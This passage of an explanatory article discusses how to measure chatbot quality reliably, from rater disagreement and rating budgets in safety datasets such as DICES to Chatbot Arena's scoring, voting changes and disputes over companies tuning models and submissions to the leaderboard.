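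Under this rule, the verdict depends on how many questions the team asks. Suppose a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions, independently each time. With 16 questions, the rater would call about 28% of harmless replies unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). With the 24 questions in DICES-990, the figure would be 38%, so the overall verdicts from the two parts are not directly comparable. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models predict people's answers, replaces the DICES-990 questionnaire with one question about whether the reply seems unsafe for any reason. People who saw only that question might well have answered differently.

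The Stanford toxicity dataset has the more usual design of many items with few raters each. It contains 107,620 social media comments and ratings from 17,280 people. Five people rated each comment on a five-step scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic".

### Majority label, share or distribution

Suppose 100 people rate two replies. For the first, 52 choose safe, 42 unsafe and 6 unsure. For the second, the numbers are 95, 3 and 2. If the benchmark's indication is the majority label, both replies are labeled safe. If it is the share of raters who chose unsafe, the indications are 0.42 and 0.03, and a developer would probably want to look at the first reply again. The full distribution also preserves the "unsure" answers.

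The choice of raters matters too. For DICES-350, a trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. The expert alone judged 30% of conversations unsafe, and the crowd's majority alone judged 4% unsafe. A system that reproduced the crowd's majority labels perfectly would score 66% against the expert labels.

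A majority label can also bias a system's score, as Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, prove for tasks with no correct answer beyond people's own judgements. They assume that a system is useful to the extent that it agrees with a randomly chosen person. If 60% of people would call a reply unsafe, a system that calls it unsafe deserves 0.6. Against the majority of three raters, its expected score is

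0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65.

With five raters it is 0.68, and with a very large panel it approaches 1.

This bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 100 replies, and 55% of people would call each of the first 60 safe, but only 10% would call each of the other 40 safe. A system that always answers "safe" matches the majority of a very large panel on 60 replies, and one that always answers "unsafe" matches it on 40. But the first system agrees with a random person only 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and the second 63%. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a system against each rater separately and averaging the scores.

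Their advice changes when every item has a correct answer and an obvious mistake does no more harm than a borderline one. They then recommend scoring against the correct answers, such as biopsy results for suspected tumours. If those answers are unavailable, no panel size is guaranteed to give the right score. Chatbot safety may or may not fit this case, depending on what a company wants to measure. If the company thinks its policy gives one right answer for every reply, it will treat a split vote as a sign of a hard case. But if it wants to know how many users a reply would upset, it can only consult the users' opinions.

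### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and colleagues call differences between raters diversity rather than bias, because "bias" suggests something to remove. Aroyo and Welty argued in a 2015 essay against the idea that each item has one true label. On this view, a split vote can show that a reply is ambiguous, or that people with different experiences see different dangers in it, and a majority label discards both kinds of information.

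However, how much people appear to disagree depends on the statistic. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than members of other groups did when agreement was measured by inter-rater reliability, but White raters did when it was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. This may be because inter-rater reliability corrects for chance agreement. If the members of a group each called 90% of replies safe at random, the most popular answer would get about 90% of their votes on every reply, but their reliability would be about zero.

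Some disagreement is also error. The team removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A rater who sincerely found all 350 replies safe would fail the same-label check, so even a team that values disagreement has to decide which answers to believe. Aroyo and colleagues accept that telling sincere differences from mistakes, badly designed questions and poor items needs more work.

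An incomplete definition of the measurand creates definitional uncertainty, which adds to the disagreement among raters. For example, "whether this reply is unsafe" does not specify for whom, in which country or under whose policy. But disagreement does not measure definitional uncertainty, because careless raters would disagree even under a perfect definition, and raters from similar backgrounds might all interpret a vague one the same way.

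A team can reduce definitional uncertainty by choosing a different measurand, such as the share of American adults who would answer "yes" to at least one of the 16 questions. This share has a nearly unique value even if opinion is evenly split, because disagreement is part of what it measures. The team still has to specify the year and how much weight each group gets. Of the 104 DICES-350 raters left after the removals, 49 belonged to Generation Z, the youngest age group, so a simple average leans towards young people's views. Whether the 16 questions cover what people mean by safety is a question of validity, as it was for word similarity.

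A benchmark must still commit to one indication, because a company either releases a chatbot or holds it back, and a ranking needs one number per system. Publishing the full distribution only postpones the choice, since someone must then decide how to compare a system's distribution with the raters'. But committing to one indication doesn't justify discarding the individual ratings. A team can use the majority label in its main table and also publish the ratings, so that others can try a different indication. The team does need to choose its indication before it hires raters, because the best number of raters per item depends on that choice.

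### Dividing a fixed budget

A benchmark with N items and K ratings per item needs N × K ratings. If that total is limited to 1,000, the designers could collect one rating for each of 1,000 conversations or 100 ratings for each of ten. The problem is to find the split that best shows that one system is better than another.

For a score that averages over individual ratings, such as the one Resnick and colleagues recommend, the answer follows from a standard formula. If the score varies between items with variance σ_I², and between raters of the same item with variance σ_R², the variance of its mean is

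σ_I²/N + σ_R²/(NK).

For a fixed total number of ratings, NK, the standard error is smallest with one rater per item (K = 1), because the first term shrinks as items are added while the second stays the same. If σ_I is 0.3 and σ_R is 0.4, the standard error is about 0.016 with 1,000 items and one rater each, but 0.033 with 100 items and ten raters each.

Other metrics first combine the ratings for each item, which changes how many raters and items a benchmark needs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) studied these metrics by simulation, because no real dataset has enough ratings to try every split between items and raters. The simulation fits curves to the averages and standard deviations of each item's ratings in a real dataset. For each simulated item, it draws an average and a standard deviation from these curves,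 then draws K simulated human ratings from a normal distribution with those values. It moves any rating that falls off the scale to the nearest end.

The program draws K responses from system A in the same way, so A imitates the raters perfectly. For system B, it first shifts each item's average by a random amount between −ε and +ε, so B is worse by construction and a good test should detect this. To see what chance alone would produce, the program pools the two systems' responses and draws new responses for both systems from the pool. The p-value is the average share of these chance results that are at least as extreme as the difference between A and B. The team typically used 10,000 repetitions and counted a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

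They compared the systems by three metrics:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the distance between a system's average response and the raters' average, averaged over items. The comparison uses the difference between B's MAE and A's.
- Wins is the share of items on which A's average is closer to the raters' average than B's is.
- Mean earth mover's distance (MEMD) compares whole distributions, by how much of one would have to move, and how far, to match the other.

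The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that reached significance at ε = 0.1, with the best K in brackets.

| Dataset | What people judged | MAE | Wins | MEMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Toxicity | Toxicity of comments | 2,000 (100) | 5,000 (100) | 4,000 (100) |
| MultiDomain Agreement | Offensiveness of tweets | 20,000 (100) | 40,000 (100) | 20,000 (100) |
| Amazon reviews | Products | 4,000 (100) | 10,000 (100) | 25,000 (100) |
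| HS-Brexit | Hate speech in tweets | 100,000 (100) | 100,000 (100) | 50,000 (100) |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse in chatbot dialogues | 10,000 (100) | 20,000 (100) | 10,000 (100) |
| ArMIS | Misogyny in Arabic tweets | 20,000 (100) | 40,000 (100) | 20,000 (100) |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Hate speech in comments | 4,000 (10) | 5,000 (5) | 4,000 (10) |

For six of the seven datasets, 100 raters per item works best on every metric. The total number of ratings needed depends heavily on how much the systems differ, which is measured by ε. With ε = 0.2, 500 toxicity ratings are enough under mean absolute error (MAE), with K = 50 raters per item. With ε = 0.05, no split between the number of items and raters per item reached significance for HS-Brexit on any metric.

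More raters per item help MAE separate systems because even a perfect system's average differs from the raters' average by chance. Suppose system A is perfect, system B is off by 0.1 on every item, and ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one rating per item, the expected MAE is 0.226 for A and 0.240 for B, so chance differences hide nearly all of B's error. With 25 ratings per item, the expected MAE is 0.045 for A and 0.102 for B. A budget of 1,000 ratings then covers only 40 items, but the gap between the systems grows from about 2 standard errors to nearly 6.

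Homan and colleagues conclude that Wins, unlike the other two metrics, benefits more from extra items than from extra raters. The table doesn't show this, although at ε = 0.2 Wins needed fewer raters per item than MAE in five datasets and the same number in two. They also write that a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item under MAE, but they don't say which dataset or value of ε this applies to.

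In these simulations, K is also the number of responses from each system, so the results do not carry over directly to a benchmark that records one answer per system. The simulations also extrapolate far beyond their data, because most of the seven datasets have three to six ratings per item, which is little evidence of how the opinions of 100 people would be distributed.

### Four metrics on DICES and toxicity

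*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to category labels and included DICES-350. Its simulated raters choose safe, unsafe or unsure, with probabilities that vary by conversation. System A has the same probabilities as the raters, and system B's are a weighted average of the raters' probabilities (weight 1 − ε) and random noise (weight ε). The table gives the smallest budget that produces a significant result at ε = 0.3, again with the best K in brackets. For toxicity, the paper used two categories instead of the five-step scale.

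| Metric | What it compares | DICES-350 | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Most common label | 1,000 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Total variation | Sum of the differences in each label's share | 500 (80) | 1,000 (120) |
| Wins | Which system has the smaller total variation on each item | 1,000 (20) | 2,500 (1) |
| KL divergence | Distributions, with a heavy penalty for missing labels that people use | 1,000 (300) | 1,000 (200) |

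The best number of raters for the same conversations therefore ranges from 1 to 300, depending on the metric. Accuracy works best with one rater because a large panel hides B's fault. Suppose 70% of people would call a reply safe and the rest unsafe. A gives the same mix of answers, while B, with 30% noise split evenly between the two labels, answers "safe" 64% of the time. With one response each, A matches the human label 58% of the time and B 55.6%. With hundreds of responses each, the most common label is "safe" for the raters and both systems, so both systems score 100%.

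Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that one to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters. The figure of 1,000 applies to a system with a fairly large fault, measured with a suitable metric. The 500 ratings for total variation would also cover only about six conversations. About 7% of DICES-350 conversations are on medical topics, so a random six would include none of them about 65% of the time (0.93⁶). Such a test could detect that B's answers are noisier in general, but not that B gives dangerous medical advice.

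The best number of raters per item (K) also depends on whether researchers express uncertainty as a p-value or a confidence interval. For total variation on DICES, with 500 ratings, 80 raters per item gave the lowest p-value, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval.

### The same raters on every conversation

Both simulations treat each item's ratings as independent of every other item's, but a strict rater is strict about many conversations. Pandita, Welty and colleagues accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026) by resampling real ratings. In one version, they drew a new set of K raters for each DICES-350 conversation. In the other, they drew K raters once and used their ratings of every conversation. The second version better models repeating DICES-350 with a new panel, because the new raters would again judge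 all the conversations.

System A was a fresh sample of human ratings, and system B was a similar sample with a share ε of its ratings randomly altered. The table shows five of the eight metrics at ε = 0.3. MAE here is the average absolute difference between label distributions, so it is essentially total variation on another scale. Jensen–Shannon distance also compares distributions.

| Metric | Fresh raters per conversation: budget, best K, p-value | Same raters throughout: budget, best K, p-value |
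|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1,000, K = 40, 0.020 | 1,000, K = 100, 0.032 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1,000, K = 40, 0.026 | 1,000, K = 100, 0.037 |
| Wins | 1,000, K = 100, 0.026 | 1,000, K = 100, 0.035 |
| KL divergence | 2,500, K = 100, 0.031 | 2,500, K = 100, 0.042 |
| Accuracy | 5,000, K = 40, 0.019 | 5,000, K = 40, 0.045 |

When the same raters judge all the conversations, every p-value rises, and the best K moves from 40 to 100 for MAE and Jensen–Shannon distance. The team tried no K above 100, so the best value may be higher. Smaller faults can also require a larger budget. At ε = 0.2, the MAE budget rises from 1,000 to 2,500, and accuracy no longer reaches significance with any budget up to 50,000.

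A benchmark needs more raters per conversation when the same people judge every conversation. Suppose a team wants to estimate the overall share of unsafe verdicts, and the share of replies that each rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 0.15 between raters. With 40 new raters for each of 25 conversations, differences in strictness contribute 0.15/√1,000 ≈ 0.005 to the standard uncertainty. If the same 40 people judge all 25 conversations, those differences contribute 0.15/√40 ≈ 0.024, because each person's strictness affects every item and adding items can't average it out. A panel of 100 would reduce this to 0.015.

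For accuracy on DICES, the best K is 40 here but was 1 in the 2025 simulation, so these recommendations depend on how researchers simulate the ratings as well as on the metric. The toxicity results also depend on the simulation. The same people rated each batch of 20 comments, and when Pandita and colleagues kept the batches together, the smallest budget for MAE rose from 500 to 1,000 and the best K from 9 to 20. But only five people rated each comment, so a simulated panel of 20 includes the same people several times. When the team cut DICES to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for toxicity. The lower K for toxicity may therefore be due to a shortage of raters in the data, so it isn't good evidence that toxicity needs fewer raters than safety.

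### Why one rating per translation was enough

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend one rating per item. They studied machine translation, where professional translators mark each error and how serious it is, and a formula converts the marks into a score. Their data covers 181 documents, with 15 systems translating into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, rated every system's version of each document.

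The team simulated many smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, then compared pairs of studies. They measured stability by *stable ranking probability*, the proportion of ordered pairs in which every significant difference between systems in the first study goes in the same direction in the second. Studies with one rating for each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

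This is what the variance formula predicts, because Riley and colleagues rank systems by their average scores, which doesn't require knowing how raters divide on any one document. Total variation and MAE, by contrast, compare opinions item by item. Their data also shows how much noise individual documents contribute. Two translators' rankings of the systems had an average Kendall's τ of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on a single document, but 0.69 and 0.85 over all the documents they shared.

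The design also removes much of the effect of strict raters. Riley and colleagues recommend that the same person rate every system's translation of a document, so that a strict rater lowers all the scores together. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without any grouping. A safety benchmark could do the same by having one rater judge every chatbot's reply to the same prompt.

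The raters also differ. The translators were trained professionals with detailed instructions, while the DICES team recruited a varied panel because it expected people to disagree. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit non-experts, and they tested only one and two ratings per item. Their result is good evidence for spreading ratings across many items when the goal is to rank systems by average quality, but it is little help in deciding how many people a team needs to learn how a population divides over one reply.

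### Whether ordinary statistics is enough

None of these calculations requires the vocabulary of metrology. In *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on analysing evaluations of language models, the speaker argues that generalized linear models have existed for 51 years and solve nearly all versions of the problem. Survey statisticians also have a formula for a cost that the N × K budget ignores. Someone has to write each adversarial conversation, so a new item may cost much more than another rating. If an item costs c_I and a rating c_R, the best K for an average score is

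K = (σ_R/σ_I) × √(c_I/c_R).

With the earlier values of 0.4 and 0.3, and a conversation that costs as much as 20 ratings, the best K is about 6 instead of 1.

NIST has made a similar case for existing methods. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how much results vary between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a related Bayesian method called HiBayES. For DICES, a model of this type could be

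log[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = μ + a_i + b_j,

where p_ij is the probability that rater j calls reply i unsafe, μ is a constant, a_i reflects how unsafe the reply seems to people in general and b_j is the rater's strictness. The estimated variances of a and b would help a team decide whether to pay for more conversations or more raters.

According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, evaluators should also state which of two quantities they are estimating. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's performance on the fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two systems can differ significantly on the first but not on the second, because estimates of the second also include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Metrologists call this choice of quantity defining the measurand, and statisticians call the chosen quantity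 the estimand.

The objection is therefore right about the calculations, and largely right about the words. But a statistical model can only separate the effects of factors that someone has varied and recorded. NIST's examples are three benchmarks with answer keys, so its analysis covers how systems are scored but not how the labels are made. An evaluator could add raters to the model, as in the DICES formula, but could not estimate the effect of the 16 questions if every rater answered the same 16. A narrow confidence interval around the crowd's verdict also would not show that experts disagree with that verdict in a third of conversations.

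The VIM's entries on measurement procedure and reproducibility are still useful here as a guide to what to record. A good statistician would ask for the same information, but benchmark makers often don't supply it. Pandita and colleagues found few datasets they could use, because public benchmarks often leave out identifiers that show which ratings came from the same person. No statistical model can estimate b_j without those identifiers.

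## Chatbot Arena and its changing voting procedure

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names, and the vote counts towards a public ranking. The DICES raters judged conversations that a research team had collected in advance, but on Chatbot Arena visitors write the prompts and AI companies keep supplying new models, so the items, the raters and the systems all change from month to month.

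LMSYS, a research organisation, began collecting votes in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes by January 2024. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It has separate rankings for text, code, search, images, video and other uses. In 2026 the company that runs it, also called Arena, reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million total votes and annualised revenue of $100 million.

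### What a vote measures

Visitors can ask anything and can continue the conversation before they vote. In the standard procedure they have four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Arena doesn't count votes from a separate mode in which users pick the two models, because those users know which models they are comparing. The indication is the vote in the first measurement and the model's score in the second. Nobody can repeat a single vote exactly, because the next visitor will bring a different prompt.

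The principle of measurement is that people can say which of two answers they prefer. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they thought it would be hard to get many different people to apply one grading standard. As with word similarity, the principle doesn't explain which features of an answer make people prefer it.

The measurand is only partly defined. Chiang and colleagues aim for the scores that would best fit the votes if every pair of models were equally likely to be compared, but they do not specify who should vote or what the prompts should be about. In practice, a score describes how often the site's visitors preferred a model's answers to whatever they asked during some period, so it needs a date, as the relatedness of "Arafat" and "peace" did.

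### From votes to scores

A simple win rate would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. Chatbot Arena at first used Elo ratings, from chess, and then changed to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives each model one score R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

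The odds of A winning are therefore 10^((R_A − R_B)/400) to 1. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 50 points means odds of 10^0.125 ≈ 1.33 to 1, or a 1.33/2.33 ≈ 57% chance. A lead of 10 points means a 51.4% chance.

The model can compare systems that were never paired in a vote, because odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. In points, these odds are leads of 120 and 191, which add up to 311. A program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. "Both are bad" votes fit this scheme poorly, because they compare the two answers with a standard in the voter's mind, and the formula contains only the gap between the two systems' scores. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves these votes out of its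 analysis.

Adding 500 points to every score would not change any model's predicted chance of winning, so the organisers have to fix the scale's zero arbitrarily. They set one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with 1,500 points is not 50% better than one with 1,000, and Belz's CV*, which divides by the mean, is useless here.

The formula also assumes that a single number per model is enough to predict votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1.8 million votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. They explain that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those. If the factor applies to the score gap, a new version 50 points ahead of the old one would win about 60% of the time instead of 57%. Correcting for this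 hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the error matters mainly to a company comparing its new version with its old one.

### What the published intervals cover

The site publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score, a Type A estimate calculated from the scatter of the votes. Suppose two models meet 1,000 times and one wins 571 votes. The standard error of its win rate is √(0.571 × 0.429/1,000) ≈ 0.016, so the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 60%, or a lead of 28 to 72 points. Under the current rules, last updated in April 2026, Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, and typically more.

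To check how much scores vary by chance, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues argue that this gives an advantage to anyone who can submit twice and keep the better score. The organisers replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. They are right about the noise, since each interval extends about 21 points either way and the 17-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error. But the same noise means that the four places between the copies were not meaningful either.

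The intervals do not include uncertainty from the choice of voters and prompts, because the voters are whoever visits the site. They also treat votes as independent. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes from a log running to August 2024 and found that the most active 1% of voters had cast 22% of them. Allowing for events that affect all the votes in a week raised the standard error of the paper's main result from 0.07 to 0.18. That result concerns "both are bad" votes, so the figures don't apply to the scores, but they show that votes from the same week can share errors. The vote data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* have no voter identifiers, so outsiders cannot correct for prolific voters.

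### Two votes that decided first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Its method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates all the scores to confirm the result. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

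In the two decisive votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such an upset affects the score up to twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model, because the rating formula assigns it a very low probability. Even so, two votes can shift the score of a model with thousands of votes by only a fraction of a point. The two leading models must therefore have been nearly tied, and which one was published in first place was largely determined by chance.

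This was a search for the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never have changed the leader. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, changing the leader took the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because of its expert judges and its questions, but it also compared only six models, whose scores may have been further apart. The Chatbot Arena site partly addresses the problem by showing ties when models' intervals overlap, though Huang and colleagues still found cases in which a model lost its place as sole leader after they removed a small share of the votes.

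### Ten changes to the procedure

Since July 2025 the organisers have recorded changes in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The table combines its main entries with earlier changes.

| Date | Change | Part of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | New "both are bad" button | Possible answers |
| By March 2024 | Bradley–Terry scores in place of Elo | Calculation |
| August 2024 | Optional correction for length and formatting | Calculation |
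| April 2025 | Version of the correction that adds emoji and emotional tone | Calculation |
| 14 July 2025 | Filters for very common prompts (about 10% of votes) and for attempts to learn a model's identity (under 4%) | Votes counted |
| 23 July 2025 | More weight for rarely seen match-ups; new formula for intervals | Calculation |
| September 2025 | Filter for users with anomalous voting patterns | Votes counted |
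| January 2026 | More consistent use of the filters on all votes | Votes counted |
| March 2026 | Votes on videos only from the person who wrote the prompt | Voters |
| May 2026 | Votes from ordinary chats that the site turned into comparisons | Prompts and voters |

LMArena has also changed how it chooses which models to compare. In May 2025, it gave a new model five times the basic sampling weight until it had 3,000 votes, and gave the top ten models three times the basic weight. Under the 2026 rules, sampling is typically uniform, with increases for new and leading models.

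Under the rule that Welty and colleagues proposed with WordSim-353, every change in the table would create a new instrument. To decide whether two scores are comparable, it is more useful to ask whether the organisers can undo the change. They can do this for a new filter or formula by applying it to all the old votes and recalculating every score. When they did so in January 2026, the rankings barely moved. Two scores from the same day's leaderboard use the same filters and formula, but a score quoted in an old press release is not comparable with today's.

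The correction for style is a change of calculation that also changes the measurand. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The length term is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so that 520 words against 500 counts as a small difference (0.02) and 40 against 20 as a large one (0.33). The program estimates from the votes how much z improves a model's chances, and the remaining score describes how the model would do if both answers had the same style. LMSYS (2024) published the first results on 28 August 2024. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect.

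This resembles correcting the length of a steel rod from 23 °C to 20 °C, except that engineers know from separate experiments how much steel expands, while Li and colleagues estimate the effect of answer length from the same votes they are correcting. They acknowledge that a longer answer may also be better, for instance because it explains its reasoning, in which case the correction removes some of the quality along with the style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, after newer models began writing more expressively.

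Recalculating scores cannot show how today's voters would have judged the answers of 2023. The change of May 2026 shows how much the way votes are collected can affect the scores. Arena had begun turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons, which brought in longer and harder prompts and more coding. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena added terms to the formula to correct for both biases, but not for the change in subject matter. Suppose a new model beats an old one on 75% of coding prompts and 50% of all others. If 20% of prompts are about coding, the new model wins 55% of votes and leads by 35 points. If 40% are about coding, it wins 60% and leads by 70 points, although neither model has changed.

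Arena has handled some redefinitions more openly than others. One of its 2026 rankings of AI agents measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed command. In October, Arena began measuring the number of failures per command instead and changed the name from "Bash Recovery" to "Bash Reliability". Two weeks earlier, it had redefined "Steerability" just as thoroughly but kept the name. It promised to recalculate older scores for both measures.

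### Stricter voters

Chen and colleagues checked for drift in the voting by using models that never change, much as a laboratory checks a thermometer against melting ice. These models were either published as fixed versions or available for anyone to download. They studied 1.26 million votes comparing two such models between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in each of 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

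Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise, which persisted on easy English prompts and after corrections for subject and difficulty. Chen and colleagues also found a rise of 1.90 points a month among voters they could follow for at least a month, so new voters were not the only cause. They followed voters by network address, which several people can share. The researchers conclude that people's standards rose as better models became familiar. Across the whole site, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the average model by then would have beaten its 2023 counterpart 78% of the time.

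Votes that picked a winner were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of them showed no trend (0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). This supports the principle the leaderboard relies on, but only for those months. In 2023, when there were few votes, the stronger model's share had fallen by up to 9.4 percentage points. A fall from 72% to 63% would shrink a lead of 164 rating points to 92. The log also ends before most of the changes in the table.

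Models that do not change could serve as reference standards for later periods. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The method requires old models to stay in use, but the site regularly retires them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by April 2025, while the official list of retired models had 47. The organisers have since promised to record every retirement publicly.

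### Private variants and unequal sampling

Companies can test unreleased models on the site under code names. In a search of votes from January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 such variants from Meta, before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. A company could publish the best variant and withdraw the rest without revealing their scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

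Choosing the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upwards. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical variants will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. LMArena estimates the bias at 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily.

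LMArena has the better argument about the effect of luck alone. But real variants differ, and a company that tests 27 of them can find out which one Arena's voters like best. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about two standard errors. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps companies find their best model. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that hiding the other variants' scores encourages gaming and withholds useful information about how well a company is doing.

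The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024) had published rules in March 2024 that let a company test an unreleased model and withdraw it. LMArena conceded that it needed to say explicitly that companies could test several models at once, and it added that statement in May 2025. Since September 2025, LMArena has marked a model first tested in private as "preliminary" until it receives enough votes after its release.

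Chatbot Arena showed some models far more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. The organisers say they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that weighting the votes keeps the scores unbiased. Weighting can correct for how often models are compared, but the score of a model with few votes still has a wide confidence interval.

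Unequal sampling also gives some companies more data, since they receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. They estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9%, but LMArena objected that the share for open models was 40.9%. Most of this difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues put models whose weights are public but whose training is not in a separate category, with 29.7% of the data, and the two categories together make up 38.6%.

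"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment on whether training with Chatbot Arena conversations helps a model. Raising their share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Results on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't directly show a gain with human voters. It is still reasonable evidence that a company can train for this kind of test without making its model much better at other things.

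### Models adapted to the voters

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well on the site, but the tested version differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the organisers described the tested version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the downloadable version to the ranking separately. Under the 2026 rules, a company that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will sell or publish.

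AI companies change their models in response to leaderboards. In the essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and co-authors (2026) argue that AI measurements are not independent of the models they measure, because the same competition shapes both. Once a score becomes a target, they argue, companies improve it in ways that may not improve the model. They conclude that every AI metric will decay. They recommend using several measures that constrain one another, having independent reviewers check whether each still tracks its purpose, and giving every evaluation framework an expiry date.

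Their comparison with Volkswagen shows that physical measurements can also mislead when the maker of the object knows the test and profits from the result. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Even perfect measurements of the exhaust during the test would have given a misleading picture of the car's emissions on the road.

The Llama 4 Maverick case resembles the Volkswagen case because the version tested differed from the version people received. If a developer instead trains a model to please voters and releases that same model, its high score is correct as long as the measurand is what visitors prefer. Reading that score as a measure of accuracy or general ability is an error of validity.

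Votes on Arena do not alter a model while visitors are using it. People at the company developing the model decide which variants to submit, what data to train on and which version to release, and the organisers can regulate some of those decisions, as they did after the Maverick episode. Gasser and co-authors therefore go too far in claiming that nothing intervenes between an AI evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. It is also uncertain whether every metric must decay fast enough to become useless. New prompts arrive daily, so a company can't simply memorise the answers, though it can still learn what kind of answer visitors like.

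Their advice to use several measures is sounder, and Arena has partly followed it. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as preference in July 2026. If a model rose only in the preference ranking, that would suggest its makers had improved its appeal more than its accuracy. AutoEvals, another ranking from the same month, is a weaker check because it uses AI models built on visitors' past votes and so probably reflects the same preferences.

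## HealthBench and the calibration of a model grader against physicians

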